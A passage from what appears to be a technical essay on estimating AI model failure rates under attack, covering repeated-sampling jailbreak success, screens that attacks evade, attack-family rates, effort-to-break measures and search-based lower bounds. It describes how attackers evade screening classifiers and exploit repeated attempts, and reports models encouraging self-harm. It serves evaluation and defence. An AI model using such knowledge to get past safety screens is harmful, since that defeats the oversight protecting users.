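Reviewing one output per prompt is the best plan for estimating the average, but it cannot distinguish these models. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs repeated outputs for at least some prompts. The steep rise in Angell and colleagues' repeated-sampling data suggests that real models often resemble model A more than model B. Repetition also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer test queries than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 attempts per query.

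Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison reporting that one attack on a Llama 2 model from 2023 succeeded for 89% of requests and another for only 31%. The first figure came from picking the most harmful-looking of 392 answers to each request, and the second from a single answer. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the two figures do not show which attack is better.

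Chouldechova and colleagues sent a Llama 2 model each of the 160 requests mentioned above 50 times, without any attack. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as harmful. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study had reached 88% with about the same number of attempts. The studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of that attack's apparent success may have come from repeated attempts.

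The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts may not be. An attacker who learns from each refusal will succeed sooner, and a service that suspends accounts will make success less likely. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working and a 1 in 100 chance of getting the account suspended. Suspension is then about 100 times as likely to come first, and the attacker's chance of success falls from 63% over 10,000 attempts to 1%. An attacker with 100 accounts would again have a 63% chance of succeeding.

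### Severity

A developer may care more about the harm that failures cause than about their number. Suppose a million answers include 2,000 mild failures and one that gives an attacker working instructions for a weapon. That answer adds 0.0001 percentage points to the failure rate. If it does 10,000 times as much harm as a mild failure, it accounts for 83% of the total harm.

The estimators described earlier can also measure average harm if the experts give each output a harm score h instead of a label of 0 or 1. The weights stay the same. This estimate is also unbiased, but it is far less precise when a few very large scores make up most of the total. In this example, a sample of 100,000 answers would have a 90% chance of missing the weapon instructions. If it did, its estimate of average harm would be about a sixth of the true value. In such cases, the developer would do better to report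 what attackers can achieve than to rely on an average.

Littlewood and colleagues recommend modelling rewards as well as counting breaches, since breaches differ in value. The attacker's gain may also differ from the owner's loss. For example, a company may lose a great deal from an embarrassing answer that is worthless to the person who provoked it.

The failure rate can also stay the same when a model's defences improve. Suppose 100 attackers each keep trying until they succeed. If 1 attempt in 100 works, they send about 10,000 prompts and cause 100 failures. If a new model makes each attempt ten times less likely to work, they send about 100,000 prompts and still cause 100 failures. If each model gives ten million answers in total, the attacks add about 1 in 100,000 to the failure rate in both cases. If each attacker instead gave up after 100 failed attempts, about 63 would succeed against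 the old model and about 10 against the new one, so the failure rate would fall. A change in the rate therefore depends on how long attackers keep trying as well as on the model.

### Attacks that also evade the screen

An attack that gets past a model's training may get past the screen too. In the worked example, suppose a new attack makes up 0.04% of traffic, works half the time, and always evades the screen. The 100,000 sampled outputs then include 20 failures from this attack, all in the unflagged stratum, which previously contained about 20.

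The two-phase estimate is still unbiased, since these prompts are in the frame and every unflagged output has a known chance of review. But that chance is only 1 in 70, so in 75% of samples the experts review none of the 20. When they review one, it adds 0.07 percentage points to the estimate, three and a half times as much as all 20 add to the true failure rate. A developer who looks at a single month's result will usually see no sign of the attack.

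Even attackers who learn to evade a screen cannot evade random selection, because what they write does not affect which outputs it picks. This is a good reason to give every output a minimum chance of review, even if the screen rates it harmless. If the production filter also serves as the screen, attackers can see what it blocks and adjust their prompts. A separate screen for measurement, whose verdicts users never see, gives them no such feedback.

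A second screen of a different kind can also help. Piet and colleagues built one that tests whether a suspicious prompt makes a model answer other requests that the model should refuse. When each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, this screen missed 4.1% of attacks and the self-retraining detector missed 0.2%. But the screen found some new kinds of attack that the detector had missed.

In the example, suppose a second screen picks out 980 of the 98,000 unflagged outputs, including 15 of the 20 failures. These outputs can form a separate stratum. If the experts spend 300 of their 2,000 reviews on it, they will find four or five of the 15 failures on average and will miss all of them less than 1% of the time. The other five failures remain in the large stratum, where the experts will probably not see them.

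### Separate rates for each family of attacks

A developer can prepare for changes in attackers' behaviour by estimating a separate failure rate for each family of attacks (prompts that rely on the same trick). Suppose adversarial prompts make up 1% of traffic and belong to three families.

| Family | Share of adversarial prompts | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 5% |
| C | 10% | 30% |

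The average failure rate on adversarial prompts, θ_Q, is 5.1%. If ordinary prompts fail 0.2% of the time, the overall rate is 0.25%. Both rates could rise even if attackers invented no new attacks. If all the attackers switched to family C in the table, θ_Q would be 30% and the overall rate 0.50%.

The 0.50% figure is an upper bound over a set of distributions, here every mixture of the three families at the present volume. The developer can enlarge the set to allow for new attacks. If up to a fifth of adversarial prompts might belong to unknown families that might always work, θ_Q could be as high as 0.8 × 30% + 20%, or 44%, and the overall rate could be as high as 0.64%. This is about half of the 1.2% the developer would have to allow for without the family rates.

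Another possible set contains every distribution in which no prompt is more than five times as common as it was last month. The failure rate is the sum of D(x)·p(x) over all prompts, and each term can grow at most fivefold, so the same limit applies to the total. A rate of 0.25% could rise to 1.25% at most. This bound covers an existing attack that becomes up to five times as common, but not a new attack, because a prompt with zero probability last month has zero probability in every distribution in the set.

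All these bounds depend on a judgement about what attackers might do, which no sample of past traffic can confirm. They are also subject to sampling error, because the family rates are estimated from samples. Family C makes up 0.1% of traffic, so the first-phase sample contains about 100 examples of it. If experts review them all and find 30 failures, the exact 95% interval for that family's failure rate runs from 21% to 40%.

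Automatic judges can distort comparisons between families. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail half the time and a judge correctly labels 80% of each model's answers. The measured failure rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge wrongly marks more of one model's answers as failures and misses more of the other's failures. The same can happen with two attacks on one model. Some attacks tend to produce confused answers that common judges wrongly count as harmful, which makes those attacks look more effective than they are. A developer who uses a judge to estimate each family's failure rate therefore needs some human labels from every family.

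A published rate for an attack family should also state how many attempts it allows. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, recommend reporting results at attempt budgets that the evaluator fixes in advance. For example, a developer could report the share of harmful requests that succeed within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. If the model answers a request n times and c of the answers are unsafe, an unbiased estimate of the chance of success within K attempts is

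1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K answers from n. The fraction is the chance that K answers picked at random from the n are all safe. With 2 unsafe answers out of 100, the estimate for ten attempts is 19%. The formula works only if K is no larger than n, so the evaluator cannot use 100 answers to estimate the result of 10,000 attempts without assuming something about the chances that are too small to show up.

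### Measuring the effort an attacker needs

Counting attempts works for someone who repeats a request automatically, but a skilled person may achieve more with twenty careful attempts than a script does with thousands. Littlewood and colleagues therefore proposed measuring security by effort, which can include the attacker's time, money and expertise. If E is the effort that the next breach will take, the security function

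R(e) = P(E > e)

is the probability that the system withstands an effort of e. If success comes purely at random, at a constant rate λ per unit of effort, then R(e) = exp(−λe) and the average effort needed is 1/λ.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that the rate is constant. Attackers presumably start with their most promising ideas, so success should become less likely as they work through them. They also learn from failed attempts, which should make success more likely. These tendencies may roughly cancel out, but only experiments could show this. R(e) might never fall to zero, if some systems would withstand any amount of effort. Adding up the efforts of different attackers is also questionable, because it treats 1,000 people who spend an hour each as equivalent to one person who spends 1,000 hours.

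Researchers have suggested experiments in which "tame" attackers try to break into a chosen system under observation. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) reports two experiments on how to measure effort and reward.

The UK AI Security Institute now reports how much effort it takes to break AI models. It tested two leading models, released six months apart, with requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. This improvement might hardly have changed the failure rate over ordinary traffic, because few users ask for such help.

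The precision of the factor of 40 depends on how many times the institute repeated the test. Suppose each figure comes from a single attempt to break the model and effort follows the exponential distribution above. If two models need the same effort on average, one attempt will take more than 39 times as long as the other in 5% of comparisons. The 95% interval for the true ratio therefore runs from 42/39 to 42 × 39, or about 1.1 to 1,600. The second model was probably harder to break, but testing each model with ten independent teams would give a much more precise estimate of how much harder.

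Effort also varies greatly with the kind of request and the attacker's access. Davies reports 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and finds models with publicly available weights 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A developer should therefore state the kind of request and type of access along with the effort. A more capable model does not necessarily resist attacks better. In data from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute's tests cover models released up to October 2025, so the reported times may be out of date for current systems.

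To predict how many failures attackers will cause, the developer also has to know how much effort they will put in. If a breach takes 7 hours on average and the success rate stays constant, attackers who work a combined 700 hours a month would cause about 100 breaches. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that once someone has found the first breach, some weaknesses allow many more with little effort. If the person who breaks a chat model posts the prompt online, thousands of others can use it within minutes. The time to the first breach is then more useful for estimating how long the defences will last than for estimating how many failures will follow.

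### Lower bounds from searching for failures

In 2025, the non-profit research lab Transluce developed the propensity bound (PRBO), a measure that does not require a sample of users' prompts. According to a profile of the lab in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, PRBO is a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet criteria that the evaluator writes in ordinary language. The lab uses it to train language models to search for realistic prompts that bring out a given behaviour.

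When the behaviour is very rare, nearly every prompt that the searching model tries earns no reward, so the rewards don't show which ones came closest. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's Schwettmann explains that the lab samples answers from a separate "proposal" model and uses them to calculate a smoother reward, which is also a lower bound. Chowdhury (2025), also at Transluce, calls it a variational lower bound on the probability of the behaviour.

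The general idea of such a bound follows from importance sampling. For one prompt, let P(a) again be the probability that the tested model gives answer a, and let Q be a proposal model that gives only unsafe answers. The average of P(a)/Q(a) over answers drawn from Q cannot exceed the true failure probability p, and equals it if Q can produce every unsafe answer. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

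ln p ≥ the average of ln(P(a)/Q(a)).

In the earlier example, the model can fail in two ways, each with a probability of one in a million. If Q always produces the first failure, the bound is one in a million, half the true value. If Q produces each failure half the time, every ratio is two in a million and the bound is exact. A poor choice of Q makes the bound too low but never too high, apart from sampling error and mistakes in judging the answers. This is safer than the importance sampling estimate, which can be far too high when a failure that Q rarely produces appears in the sample.

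Transluce's search found open models that encourage self-harm in response to prompts that look ordinary. A result like this proves that a problem exists, even if no log contains an example of it. But a search that finds nothing does not show that the model is safe, because a better search might have found a failure.

A lower bound for one prompt is also very little evidence of the failure rate over traffic. It contributes to θ only after being multiplied by the prompt's share of traffic, and that share is practically zero for a long prompt that nobody else has written. The bound is much more informative about a determined attacker's chances. If a search shows that the model fails on some prompt at least 1 time in 1,000, anyone who finds that prompt and can send it 1,000 times has at least a 63% chance of success.
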